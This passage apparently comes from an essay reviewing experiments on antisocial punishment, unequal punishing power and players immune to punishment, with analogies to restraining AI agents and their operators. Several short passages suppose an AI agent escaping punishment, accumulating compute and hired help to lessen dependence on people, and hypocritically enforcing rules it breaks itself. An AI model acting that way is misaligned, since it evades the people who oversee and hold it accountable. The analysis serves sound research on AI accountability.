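A more direct test counts against conformity as the main motive. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had participants play a two-person cooperation game with a series of programmed partners, of whom 60 or 40 per cent cooperated, depending on the participant's group. If people punish to enforce conformity, participants who refused to cooperate should have punished cooperators more when cooperation was rare. Instead, they punished cooperators more when it was common. That fits resentment of pressure to cooperate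 better than it fits conformity, although the programmed partners also punished anyone who exploited them, so revenge may have played a part.

The remedy depends on why players punish cooperators. Making punishment more expensive should deter players who want to get ahead, but it would do little about those angry enough to pay any price, and it would also weaken the punishment of free riders.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

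Motives alone do not explain why Athens differs from Boston, so Herrmann and colleagues examined two measures of the wider society. The first, civic norms, comes from a survey that asks people how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging on public transport. The second, an index of the rule of law, rates how far people trust and obey a society's rules and how well its police and courts work.

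Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and cooperators less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished cooperators less, but did not punish free riders significantly more or less.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that formal and informal enforcement support each other, although one might expect people to rely most on informal sanctions where the courts are weak. People who trust the police and courts to be fair may see less need for private revenge and be more willing to accept punishment as deserved. This would make informal sanctions hardest to use in the places that most need a substitute for the law.

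The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it might seem from the number of students. The 16 cities are in only 15 countries, because two are Swiss, so the rule-of-law measure takes just 15 values. The analysis treated each group of four as independent, although every group in a country shares the same score, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The rule of law is also correlated with wealth, democracy and how much inequality people accept, among other things. Sylwester and colleagues note that with so many related predictors, it is hard to tell which matter.

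A rival explanation is that students in societies where people cooperate mainly within close networks may have regarded the strangers in their group as outsiders. Antisocial punishment was higher in such societies. If this explanation is right, the same students might punish quite differently among friends or colleagues.

Whether punishment works also depends on the game's payoffs, even within one culture. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports on two games played in Southern Europe. In the standard game, antisocial punishment harmed cooperation, as it had in Athens. In the other, the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received. There, punishment raised contributions and left people better off, and people punished less. A society's norms therefore do not determine on their own whether punishment will work, and even specialists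 find it hard to predict. Statistical models that Alsobay and colleagues built from their online experiments forecast the results of new experiments better than laypeople or experts did.

### Does trust make punishment work?

Punishment might matter most where people distrust one another, because nobody there expects cooperation without it. Alternatively, it might depend on trust, because people who punish free riders rely on others to approve and do the same. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) compared these explanations by pooling 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 countries. It measured trust by the share of people in each country who say that most people can be trusted.

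Punishment raised contributions more in countries with higher trust, even after Balliet and Van Lange controlled for wealth, democracy, civic norms and other factors. But trust explained only 11 per cent of the variation between studies, and some countries do not fit the pattern. Saudi Arabia scores about as high on trust as the Netherlands, yet punishment had a large effect in the Netherlands and none in Saudi Arabia. Israel scores slightly below Greece, yet punishment worked well in Israel and failed in Greece.

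The pooled studies are also only a partly independent check, because ten of the 18 countries, including Greece, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are represented solely by experiments that Herrmann and colleagues had already run. Balliet and Van Lange also found signs that studies with null results were missing. Adjusting for the missing studies reduced the average effect of punishment from 0.77 to 0.57 standard deviations.

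### Students and their neighbours

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students. Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto (2015), in *Norms of Punishment*, compared 104 participants from the University of Bologna's usual student pool with 108 adults selected to match the Italian population in age, sex and employment. All the participants came from one region, Emilia-Romagna. They played eight rounds without punishment and then eight with it, in new groups each round. Each token spent on punishment took four tokens from the person punished.

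| | Students | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment, out of 20 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Average contribution with punishment, out of 20 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| Tokens that punishment took from a player who contributed nothing | 15.8 | 12.1 |
| Tokens that punishment took from a player who contributed everything | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The general population cooperated more than the students until punishment became possible, and less afterwards. They punished as much as the students, if anything slightly more, but aimed more of their punishment at cooperators.

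The last two rows show why this mattered. The project returned 0.5 tokens to each player for every token contributed, so contributing all 20 cost a player 10. Among students, contributing everything reduced the average loss from punishment by 13.9 tokens, more than the 10 it cost. In the general population, it reduced the loss by only 9.1 tokens, so free riders still earned slightly more. Free riders there also did not raise their contributions after being punished, whereas those among the students did.

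Both samples lived under the same courts and police, so the rule of law cannot explain the difference between them. Revenge cannot explain it either, because the general population already punished cooperators relatively more in the first round that allowed punishment. The study had only four sessions for each sample, and the punishment rounds always came second. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that results from students will hold for the public that has to enforce a rule on AI companies or their customers, even in a country where punishment works well among students.

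### Paying to punish people who use language models

People may also disagree about whether an act, such as using a large language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots), is an offence at all. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to penalise someone for using such a model.

The researchers first had 143 people in the UK count emojis in five crowded grids, for £1 plus a bonus of 20 pence per correct answer. Most could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini model, which the researchers had checked for accuracy. Another 491 people, broadly representative of the UK, then decided whether to reduce the workers' bonuses. Each had 40 pence and could remove 5 pence from a worker's £1 bonus for every penny they spent, keeping whatever they did not spend. They made 13 decisions, covering workers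 without access to the model and workers with every level of use, and the researchers carried out one decision chosen at random. All the workers had answered every question correctly, so quality of work could not explain the punishment.

| Tasks on which the worker used the model | Average share of the bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| No access to the model | 9.8% |
| 0 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 13.7% |
| 2 | 18.1% |
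| 3 | 24.6% |
| 4 | 29.6% |
| 5 | 35.8% |

Participants spent an average of about 7 pence punishing a worker who had relied on the model throughout. The worker lost about 36 pence, or 18 per cent of her £2 total pay. Even workers who had no access to the model lost some of their bonus, which suggests that a few participants would destroy money whatever the worker had done.

Honestly reporting that they had not used the model gave workers little protection from punishment. Some workers reported for themselves whether they had used it, and participants could not check these reports. Those who reported no use lost 11.5 per cent of their bonus, slightly more than the 9.7 per cent lost by workers whom the researchers had recorded as not using it. Niszczota and Grützner attribute the difference to suspicion that some of the reports were false.

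The paper calls the behaviour antisocial because destroying the money benefited nobody. It differs from antisocial punishment in a public goods game, since the workers had no common project to support. The participants seem to have penalised what they saw as unearned pay, and they rated heavier users as lazier and less competent. Their sanctions fell entirely on the users because the experiment gave them no way to penalise Google and the model had no bonus to lose.

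Counting emojis is unlike most office work, where people may judge the use of AI differently. Participants also saw many levels of use side by side, which may have drawn their attention to it. Workers who reported their own use did not have the option to stay silent, which people often have at work. The workers had no further tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether punishment would have changed their behaviour. Participants who regularly used language models increased their punishment less steeply as a worker's reliance grew, so such sanctions may weaken as more people use these models.

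The participants also disagreed widely about what heavy users deserved. The median participant destroyed 20 per cent of the bonus of a worker who had used the model on every task. The average was 36 per cent, with some participants destroying nothing and others the whole bonus. The researchers had offered the workers the model's help, and no rule forbade accepting it. Sanctions can steer behaviour only if the people who impose them roughly agree on who deserves punishment. Otherwise, a worker could lose her whole bonus or none of it for the same act, depending on who judged her.

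## When some players punish harder than others

In the public goods games discussed so far, group members could punish one another on equal terms. Outside the laboratory, some people can do far more harm than others, and an AI agent or its operator may be able to hurt its critics much more than they can hurt it. Weak punishers can still restrain a strong offender, but only if their power to punish is above a certain minimum.

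### The minimum punishing power

In the running example, the lone free rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing, and the three contributors lose 24 in total. If each token spent on punishment removes r tokens from her, the contributors must together spend more than 12/r tokens to leave her worse off than if she had contributed.

The contributors hold 24 tokens each, or 72 in total, so they can afford this only if 12/r is less than 72, which means r must be greater than 1/6. At 1/6 or below, free riding would still pay even if they spent everything they have. A stricter test is whether the contributors recover the cost of punishing. If the free rider responds by contributing in the next round, the three others gain 24 tokens between them, so a single round covers that cost only if r is greater than 1/2.

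| Tokens removed per token spent | What the three contributors must spend | Rounds of cooperation needed to repay them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 3 | 1 |
| 1 | more than 12 | 1 |
| 1/2 | more than 24 | 2 |
| 1/4 | more than 48 | 3 |
| 1/6 | more than 72, which they do not have | never |

Between 1/6 and 1/2, punishment is an investment that pays off only if the free rider keeps contributing for several rounds.

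A contributor who punishes alone needs more power than the group does, because she has only her own 24 tokens to spend. She cannot outweigh the free rider's gain unless r is greater than 1/2.

More generally, punishers can make an offence unprofitable only if their punishing power exceeds the offender's gain divided by the total the punishers can spend. An offender can therefore become harder to deter without becoming tougher, by gaining more from the offence or leaving the victims with less. If the three contributors had a total of only 36 tokens, the minimum power would double from 1/6 to 1/3. It would also double if they caught the free rider only half the time, because each punishment would then have to remove more than 24 tokens.

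### What players do with more power

Contributions declined when Nikiforakis and Normann gave players a punishing power of one, even though that should be ample by this arithmetic. Their results for each group show that players achieved much more with stronger punishment and used little of it.

| Punishing power | Average contribution, out of 20 | Lowest and highest group averages | Punishment points bought, all groups | Average earnings per round |
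|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 2.5 and 7.9 | none | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 2.1 and 15.6 | 300 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 5.3 and 19.3 | 256 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 11.6 and 19.3 | 202 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 10.5 and 19.4 | 102 | 28.1 |

Players with a power of four bought about a third as many punishment points as players with a power of one. They had less free riding to punish, and each point did more damage. Their punishment removed 408 tokens over the whole game, fewer than the 512 removed at a power of two or the 606 at a power of three.

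The groups with a power of one could have afforded to deter a free rider, but each contributor had a reason to let the others pay. Players with more punishing power seem to have been more willing to pay to punish. In the final round, when punishing could no longer improve anyone's behaviour, nine of the 24 players with a power of four punished someone, compared with two of the 24 with a power of one.

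Two of the six groups with a punishment power of one contributed more than 14 tokens on average, while three contributed fewer than four. Weak punishment evidently works in some groups, so the minimum power a group needs in practice depends on who is in it.

In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both what punishers paid and how much their targets lost. They also found that cooperation lasted only when punishment was cheap for the punisher and cost the target a lot. But participants earned the least under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. In both experiments, more power to punish produced more cooperation, but the results differed on whether it left people better off.

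### Fifty tokens for one

Burnham (2014), in *Public goods with high-powered punishment*, raised the punishing power to 50. Burnham reasoned that real sanctions are often much harsher than laboratory ones, as when "three strikes" laws in states such as California lead to life imprisonment for fairly minor crimes.

At this power, one token spent on punishment removes about four times what a free rider gains. If a group of four goes from contributing nothing to contributing everything, its total earnings rise by 48 tokens per round, but one punishment point destroys 51, counting the token the punisher spends. A group that punishes even once per round therefore ends up poorer than a group that never cooperates.

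The participants were 96 students at Chapman University in California, who played six rounds and never met the same person twice. They could assign up to ten points to each of the others in their group. Because losses could be large, Burnham started most of them with 2,000 tokens ($20) and the rest with 1,500.

Contributions rose from 14.1 tokens in the first round to 19.3 in the last, when 88 per cent of players contributed everything. But the average player lost 460 tokens over the six rounds. Without punishment, a group would have averaged at least 120 tokens per player, the amount earned if nobody contributed. Contributions raised the average player's earnings 63 tokens above that minimum, but punishment took away 643.

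Players aimed most of their punishment at low contributors, but they also punished full contributors, who received an average of 2.3 punishment points in the final round and lost 115 tokens as a result. In one of the four sessions, all 24 players contributed their full 20 tokens in every round from the second onward, so nobody was free riding. They still punished each other, and each lost an average of 34 tokens per round to punishment, more than the 32 they earned from full cooperation.

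The four sessions varied widely, and the one with the most punishment accounts for much of the average loss. But players in all four earned less than they would have by contributing nothing. Average punishment doubled between the first round and the last, so there is little sign that a longer game would have helped.

At a power of three, a group can still come out ahead after some spiteful or mistaken punishment, but at 50 it can tolerate almost none. An order that withdrew an AI system from all its customers after a single breach might have the same weakness. It would probably frighten the operator into compliance, but each mistaken order would do great harm, including to customers who had done nothing wrong.

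### One strong player among three weak ones

Burnham's players all had equal power to punish one another. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace gave one player in each group of four more punishing power than the other three. They ran four versions with different degrees of inequality and two in which all players had equal power. They compared groups with the same average power to isolate the effect of inequality.

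There were good reasons to expect a strong player to help. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that a few very powerful actors can establish a pattern of behaviour even if nobody else punishes those who depart from it. A strong player can deter a free rider alone and at little cost, and so is less tempted to leave punishment to others. The rest of the group also know who is likely to punish.

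But a strong player has less to fear from punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that one player has a punishing power of six and the other three have a power of two, so the average is the same as in a group where everyone has a power of three. If a weak player free rides, the strong player can cancel the gain of 12 by spending just over two tokens. If the strong player free rides, the three weak players must together spend more than six tokens to do the same, compared with just over four in the equal group. If the strong player starts to free ride, the others may follow. Nikiforakis and colleagues also point out that cooperation becomes more fragile when it depends on one person, who might not care to enforce it.

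These advantages and disadvantages seem to have roughly cancelled out. At the same average power, unequal groups cooperated and earned as much as equal ones. Strong players contributed about as much as weak players and punished more, yet still finished with higher earnings. Since all four players receive the same return from the project, the strong players must have earned more mainly because they lost fewer tokens to punishment.

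The finding that strong players contributed as much as the others is less certain than the other findings, because an earlier version of the paper, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2007), reported that strong players contributed less.

Even if strong players do contribute their share, the experiment doesn't show how a player would behave if the others could not punish them, because every weak player could take tokens from the strong one. Punishers were also anonymous, so a strong player who lost tokens could not tell which weak player was responsible. Both conditions favour the weak, and a dispute with a powerful company or AI agent may meet neither.

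### Does the strongest member do the punishing?

An experiment with 216 students in Zurich tested more directly whether groups leave the work of punishment to their strongest member. In each round, one member of a group of four could steal half of what each of the other three had. The three victims then decided separately whether to pay to reverse the theft. If at least one did, all three got their money back, including those who had paid nothing. The groups changed every round, so victims couldn't arrange to take turns paying.

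A victim who can reverse a theft for less than she would recover prefers doing so to letting the theft stand, but she would most like someone else to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose there are three victims, and acting costs half of what each would recover. A selfish victim is indifferent between acting and waiting if there is a 50% chance that neither of the others will act. This happens when each victim acts with a probability of 0.29. The chance that at least one of them acts is then only 0.65, even though all three want their money back.

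In some groups, all three victims had to pay the same amount to reverse a theft. In others, one "strong" victim had to pay slightly less than the other two. The experimenters also varied whether reversing the theft was worthwhile for the victim who did it. In the second half of the game, thieves also had to pay a penalty if a victim reversed their theft.

| | Thefts that someone reversed | Thefts that exactly one victim reversed | How often players stole once there was a penalty |
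|---|---|---|---|
| Acting loses money, victims equal | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Acting loses money, one victim stronger | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Acting pays, victims equal | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Acting pays, one victim stronger | 81% | 66% | 21% |

The strong victim was much more likely to punish than the other two, even when punishing lost her money. Having one victim with a small advantage made it more likely that someone would punish and less likely that several would pay to punish the same theft. It also cut theft by roughly a third when the strong victim lost money by punishing, and by nearly half when she profited from it.

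This supports Axelrod's view of the strong player as an enforcer, but under favorable conditions. One punisher was always enough, the thief could not retaliate, and the strong player was also a victim, so her interests matched the group's. When those interests differ, power can make things worse. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) let only one player punish in a public goods game, and players with more power to punish increasingly abused it for personal gain.

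### Strong and weak players face to face

Biologists have suggested that punishment works best when the strong punish the weak, who don't dare retaliate. Their best-known example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish. A male sometimes works with a smaller female. Both would rather eat the larger fish's mucus, but a bite may drive that fish away and leave both cleaners without a meal. Only males chase their partners. When the female bites, the male chases her, and she then bites less the next time they feed together.

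Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested whether people behave similarly when they know who punished them. Their 120 participants at University College London played in pairs, so a punished player always knew who was responsible. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both cooperated, they earned one unit each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned three and the cooperator lost two. If both defected, they earned nothing.

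After each round, players could pay one unit to punish their partner. A strong player's punishment removed four units from the partner, and a weak player's removed one. Defecting gained a player two units whether or not the partner cooperated, so only a strong partner's punishment made it unprofitable. Players could also sit out a round, so strong players could not force weak ones to accept exploitation. Each pair played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end, and everyone played one game with a partner of equal strength and another with a partner of different strength.

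| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Cooperated and punished a partner who defected | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| Retaliated after being punished | 0% | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Sat out the round | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |

(The second row counts only cases in which the player had cooperated and the partner had not.)

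Strong and weak players both cooperated more when their partner was strong, but only by six or seven percentage points. Strong players cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds even with weak partners, whose punishment could not make defection unprofitable. However, weak partners could also defect in later rounds or sit them out, and either response would deprive the strong player of the gains from cooperating.

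These responses seem to have mattered more than punishment. Players who had defected were far more likely to cooperate in the next round if their partner had cooperated (48 per cent) than if the partner had also defected (10 per cent). Punishment by a cooperating partner did not noticeably increase cooperation further, and between two strong players it reduced it. When a strong player defected against a strong partner who had cooperated, she switched to cooperation 71 per cent of the time if the partner did not punish her and 22 per cent if the partner did.

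Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the cleaner fish. Bone and colleagues propose that people saw strong punishment as an attempt to get ahead, since a strong player gained three units relative to her partner each time she punished, while a weak player gained none. But the experiment provided only 107 opportunities to observe retaliation, which the researchers counted only when a player who had been punished for defecting went on to punish a partner who cooperated in the next round.

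### When the threat works better than the punishment

The choice between cooperating and defecting may have been too crude to show an effect of punishment, since players who already meant to cooperate next time could not cooperate more. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) therefore let another 120 participants choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both partners earned one unit for each second they cooperated together, and whoever stopped first took a bonus of six units, which they split if they chose the same time. Strong players could now remove six units for each one they spent, while weak players could still remove only one.

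Punishment again failed to make its targets more cooperative in the next round, whether the punisher was strong or weak. This time players also retaliated against weak punishers, so the complete lack of such retaliation in the first experiment was probably due to chance or to that particular game.

Players nevertheless tended to cooperate for longer with strong partners, as they had in the first experiment. The median weak player chose 3.3 seconds with a strong partner and 2.5 with a weak one, while the median strong player chose 3.9 and 3.2. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of strong punishment encouraged cooperation even though the punishment itself did not. Both can be true because the threat deters some players from cheating, and only those it fails to deter are punished.

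The payoffs may also explain why punishment had so little effect. Suppose a strong player chooses five seconds and her partner chooses four. He earns ten units and she earns four. If she punishes him, he drops to four and she drops to three. He would have earned eight by matching her five seconds, so cheating has lost him four units, but he still finishes one unit ahead of her. A player who mainly wants to beat his partner therefore has no reason to change, even though the punishment is heavy enough to deter a player who wants to earn as much as possible.

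The stakes were low in both experiments. In the second, a strong player's punishment took away 12 pence, and a dispute could not escalate within a round. A female cleaner fish that chases a larger male risks serious injury, which may be why she never does. Weak people may be similarly cautious when a strong opponent can do them lasting damage, and would then punish less often than they did in the experiments.

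These experiments may also overstate how well the strong treat the weak. Strong players in London did better when their partners kept cooperating, so a weak partner could hurt them by no longer cooperating. Customers can do the same to an operator that depends on them. But if an AI agent could get what it wanted without anyone's cooperation, people would have to rely on whatever harm they could do it directly.

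## When some players cannot be punished

In the London experiments, a weak partner could still hurt a strong one a little by paying to punish her or by no longer cooperating. Other experimenters have written rules that make some players immune to all punishment. The other players cannot cancel the 12 tokens that an immune player gains by free riding, however many tokens they have themselves. Immune players are the closest laboratory parallel to an AI agent too powerful to punish.

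### Fear and conviction

People may follow a rule because they fear punishment or because they think they should follow it, and it is hard to tell which while the threat is in place. A Zurich student who contributed all 20 tokens may have been afraid of losing money. Or she may have been a conditional cooperator, someone willing to contribute as long as others do, in a group where punishment kept the others contributing. Once the threat disappears, a student who contributed out of fear should stop, while a conditional cooperator should carry on.

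Compliance outside the laboratory can be just as hard to interpret. Maltz, Michaeli and Gavriel (2026) studied Covid-19 vaccination as an example of socially desirable behaviour that governments promote through regulation or pressure. They measured pro-sociality (roughly, willingness to benefit others) in a large representative sample in Israel as the pandemic was ending. Unvaccinated people were the most pro-social, followed by fully vaccinated people and then partially vaccinated people. A vaccine also protects the person who takes it, so refusing one is not the same as free riding. Still, compliance would have been a misleading measure of pro-sociality in this sample.

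### One immune player in each group

Burton-Chellew and Guerin (2021), in *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait*, separated the two motives in an experiment with 420 participants at the University of Lausanne. They started from Fehr and Gächter's 2002 study, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, in which no two players met twice, so punishers could never benefit from their target's later behaviour. About 80 per cent of players still punished someone, and they were more likely to punish low contributors.

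One explanation is that some people have a single altruistic disposition, known as strong reciprocity, that leads them both to cooperate and to punish those who do not. Many evolutionary models of cooperation among strangers depend on the two behaviours going together. But punishers who contribute may do so because they fear being punished themselves. To test whether punishers cooperate without this fear, Burton-Chellew and Guerin needed punishers who could not be punished.

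*Ethics Submission* (2019), Burton-Chellew's plan for the study, describes a game in which one player in each group of four could punish the other three. Those three could punish one another but not her. Everyone knew these rules, and the computer formed new groups each round so that no two people met twice. Burton-Chellew planned six rounds but reduced this to five because, with two kinds of player, some people would have met again in a sixth.

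On average, the immune players learned to stop cooperating, even though the people around them contributed a lot throughout. This counts against the idea that people contribute mainly because others do, since the immune players lacked only the threat of punishment.

The other players kept contributing at a high level even though they could not punish one member of their group. They still had reason to fear punishment from one another and from the immune player. They also met a new immune player each round, so nobody had to tolerate the same free rider twice.

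In the running example, they would also still have gained from cooperating. If three players contribute everything and an immune player contributes nothing, the three earn 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. With two immune free riders, the other two would earn only 16 each by contributing everything, less than if they contributed nothing. At a return of 0.4 tokens, full contributors gain only if there are at least three of them, whatever the size of the group.

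### What the fall in contributions means

Burton-Chellew and Guerin's result suggests that fear of punishment had motivated most of the contributions, but it describes only the average immune player. An average can fall a long way while a minority continues to contribute out of conviction.

Some of the early contributions may also have come from confusion rather than fear or conviction. A new player may not realise that each token she contributes costs her money, and may stop once she has seen a few rounds of results. Burton-Chellew's plan included a check for this. Before and after the main game, participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their groupmates. They did this once for human groupmates and once for computers. Contributing alongside computers helps nobody, so a player who does it has probably misunderstood the game.

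If confusion explains many of the early contributions, the immune players stopped because they learned that contributing lowered their own earnings, not because they stopped believing they should contribute. The vulnerable players could learn the same thing, but they also risked punishment for free riding.

The second experiment by Philippsen and colleagues gives some reason to think that conviction may still matter. This time the programmed partners did not punish participants who exploited them, so participants could defect without fear. They still cooperated more when most of their partners cooperated. Some people seem to match the cooperation around them without any threat, even though the average immune player in Lausanne did not.

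### Punishing others for free riding

The immune players often kept punishing others after they themselves had stopped contributing. They cannot have been taking revenge or forestalling an attack, because nobody could punish them. They also could not expect to profit, since they would never meet the target again. Burton-Chellew and Guerin call this punishment hypocritical and conclude that cooperation and punishment are not a single altruistic trait.

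*Punishment: one tool, many uses*, a review of research on why people and animals punish, also describes a public goods game played only once in which free riders punished others as much as cooperators did. Philippsen and colleagues observed participants who defected and then punished a partner for defecting. Both these participants and those who had cooperated punished defectors more often when most partners cooperated. Philippsen and colleagues argue that people have an intrinsic motive to punish defection. Someone who has just defected could have this motive too, if people judge others by a standard they do not apply to themselves.

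An actor's willingness to enforce a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will obey the rule when nobody can punish it. An AI agent might reliably report other agents for breaking rules and still break the same rules.

### A boss beyond punishment

The immune players in Lausanne would never see the same people again, so they gained nothing by frightening them. A powerful agent that deals with the same people repeatedly could use punishment to extract more from them. In *Hierarchy, coercion, and exploitation*, Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014) tested whether people in that position do so. In each pair, one player acted as a senior worker and the other as a junior worker, and only the senior could punish.

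The working-paper version (2012) describes the game in detail. In each round, the senior first asked the junior for a level of effort between 0 and 10. The junior could choose any level, whatever the senior had asked for. "Effort" was only a number, but each unit moved two units of money from the junior to the senior. The senior then saw what the junior had chosen and could reduce her earnings by five units for each unit he spent. Their earnings for the round were:

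senior's earnings = 12 + 2 × effort − 0.2 × punishment

junior's earnings = 24 − 2 × effort − punishment

An effort of 3 gave both players 18, so Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah treated 3 as the fair level and anything higher as exploitation. Unlike contributions to a public good, effort created no wealth, so a senior who got more than 3 was taking money from the junior.

Eighty participants at the University of Melbourne played ten rounds in fixed pairs. In half of the pairs, both players knew how effort affected both players' earnings. In the other half, the junior knew that working harder raised the senior's earnings, but not by how much, so she could not tell what level of effort would be fair.

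| Per round, on average | Informed juniors | Uninformed juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Effort the senior asked for | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| Effort the junior chose | 3.03 | 3.64 |
| Senior's earnings before punishment | 18.05 | 19.28 |
| Junior's earnings before punishment | 17.95 | 16.72 |
| Amount the junior lost to punishment | 2.49 | 4.10 |
| Junior's earnings after punishment | 15.46 | 12.41 |

(The last figure for uninformed juniors does not quite match the two above it, which imply 12.62. The working paper does not explain the difference.)

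Seniors in both versions tried to get more than a fair share, and most of them punished at some point (15 of the 20 with informed juniors and 18 of the 20 with uninformed ones). They punished juniors for disobedience as well as for low effort. At a given level of effort, an informed junior received about 0.9 more units of punishment for each unit she fell short of the senior's request.

Punishing juniors did not get the seniors what they wanted. Informed juniors gave almost exactly the fair amount and accepted the losses. Uninformed juniors gave slightly more, but they also refused most of what the seniors asked for above the fair level, apparently because they expected the seniors to take advantage of them. Punishing an informed junior had no detectable effect on her effort in the next round, and punishing an uninformed junior may have reduced it slightly. Asking for more was more effective,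 as each additional unit a senior requested was associated with about 0.3 units more effort.

Juniors could not fine a senior, but they could refuse to work for him. A junior who cut her effort from 3 to 0 lowered the senior's earnings by six units and raised her own by six, before any punishment. All of the senior's earnings above 12 came from the junior's effort, so he depended on her even though he could not be punished.

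Harsher punishment may overcome this resistance. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah describe an extortion experiment by Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter in which one player demanded part of another's money and could punish a refusal. For a fixed fee of a quarter of his own money, the first player could take away any amount of the other's, up to 16 units for each unit he paid. Most demands would have left the two players with equal earnings. But the first players asked for more as the game went on, and the second players became more likely to accept.

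### What held the seniors back

Even without any threat of punishment, seniors with informed juniors most often asked for 3, the equal split. Seniors with uninformed juniors most often asked for 6, which would have given the senior 24 units and the junior 12.

Fear of punishment cannot explain the difference, because juniors could not punish in either version. The seniors may have expected uninformed juniors to accept worse terms, or they may have cared less about fairness when the junior could not recognise unfair treatment.

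Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah looked for such a norm by asking participants, after the games, how socially acceptable various requests were. They paid participants for matching the most common answer in the session, to get them to report what they thought others believed. On a scale from 1 (very acceptable) to 4 (very unacceptable), seniors who had faced informed juniors rated a request for 5 units 2.30 on average. Seniors who had faced uninformed juniors rated the same request 1.45 on average when the junior did not know the senior's earnings. Because the seniors gave these ratings after playing, some may have been excusing what they had done.

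People rarely punish an offence they cannot see. If the norm does weaken when victims can't tell what they are losing, then conviction is least reliable in the same situations where sanctions are least available. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah suggest making workplaces more transparent, partly because managers may be less willing to act unfairly when workers can tell. Transparency could also restrain an operator whose customers cannot now see what its agents do with their data or money.

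### When the boss loses his immunity

After ten rounds, Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah surprised the players by swapping their roles for another ten. Each junior could now make demands of her former boss and punish him, and each player knew how effort affected both players' earnings.

Juniors who had been uninformed now learned how much their seniors had taken. In these pairs, first seniors who had received one more unit of effort gave, on average, 0.68 units more after the swap. The link was weaker in pairs that had been informed from the start, and it was statistically significant there only when the researchers left out one unusual pair.

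Former juniors and seniors had fairly clear ideas about how much payback was legitimate. If a boss had forced high effort out of a junior, they thought the junior could later demand the same effort from that boss, but not more.

The seniors did not know that their immunity would end, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning would have made them more generous. A warning plausibly would have, because a company that expects regulators to gain new powers has a reason to behave well beforehand. An AI agent that expects to stay beyond punishment would lack that reason.

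### From the laboratory to a powerful agent

The stakes in both experiments were low. Burton-Chellew planned to pay players 20 to 25 francs per session, and the Melbourne students earned about 40 Australian dollars. Players may be more tempted to abuse their immunity when they can gain more from it, but they may also feel worse about doing serious harm.

Anonymity probably made selfishness easier. In Melbourne, even the experimenters could not link a player's decisions to a name, because another participant, who did not know the rules, handed out the money. Powerful people and companies, by contrast, usually have a reputation to lose. An AI agent acting under its own name might have one too, if people could choose whether to deal with it.

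The experimenters also gave immunity to people who had done nothing to get it. In Melbourne, participants drew their roles from a hat, so the seniors were ordinary students. Actors who become immune through their own strength may be more ruthless than average, because ruthlessness may have helped them become immune, and they may feel more entitled to what they take. But immunity in the laboratory was certain, whereas strong actors outside it may not be sure that their opponents are powerless, and that doubt could restrain them.

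The immune players also could not use what they took to become more powerful. A senior who earned 24 units in one round had no more power over the junior in the next round. An AI agent, however, could spend its gains on computing power or on hiring people, and so become less dependent on those who might refuse to work with it.

The students had also grown up among parents, teachers and friends who could punish them, and they probably brought habits of fairness into the laboratory. This may be why so many seniors asked for an equal split when nothing forced them to. An AI agent has had no such upbringing. It may have picked up similar habits from human writing or from its developer's training, but we can't assume that from how the students behaved.

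## Punishing together: coalitions, votes and a single authority

A group can sometimes restrain someone whom none of its members could restrain alone. No coalition can hurt a player whom the rules make immune, but most strong actors are only hard to hurt.

In the running example, at a punishing power of one quarter, a contributor who spends all 24 of her tokens removes only 6 of the 12 that the free rider gained. Two contributors who spend everything cancel the gain exactly. To make free riding a losing choice, all three must punish, and each must spend a little over 16 tokens. If one backs out after the others have committed, the other two spend 32 tokens to remove 8, and the free rider still profits. A contributor who doubts that the others will join in is better off keeping her tokens, even if all three would gain in the long run from acting together.

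### Counting heads before punishing

In most punishment experiments, players decide separately, without first finding out who else is willing to punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that people in real groups coordinate by gossiping and sounding one another out, and that they hold back unless most of the group thinks the punishment is legitimate. Their model of how punishment could have evolved includes this coordination.

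In the model, groups of 18 people interact for 25 rounds on average. Some members are punishers and the rest are not. The first round has three stages:

1. Each punisher pays to signal that she is willing to punish.
2. If enough others have signalled, the punishers cooperate. Otherwise they defect. Non-punishers send no signal and defect.
3. If enough members signalled, the punishers punish everyone who defected.

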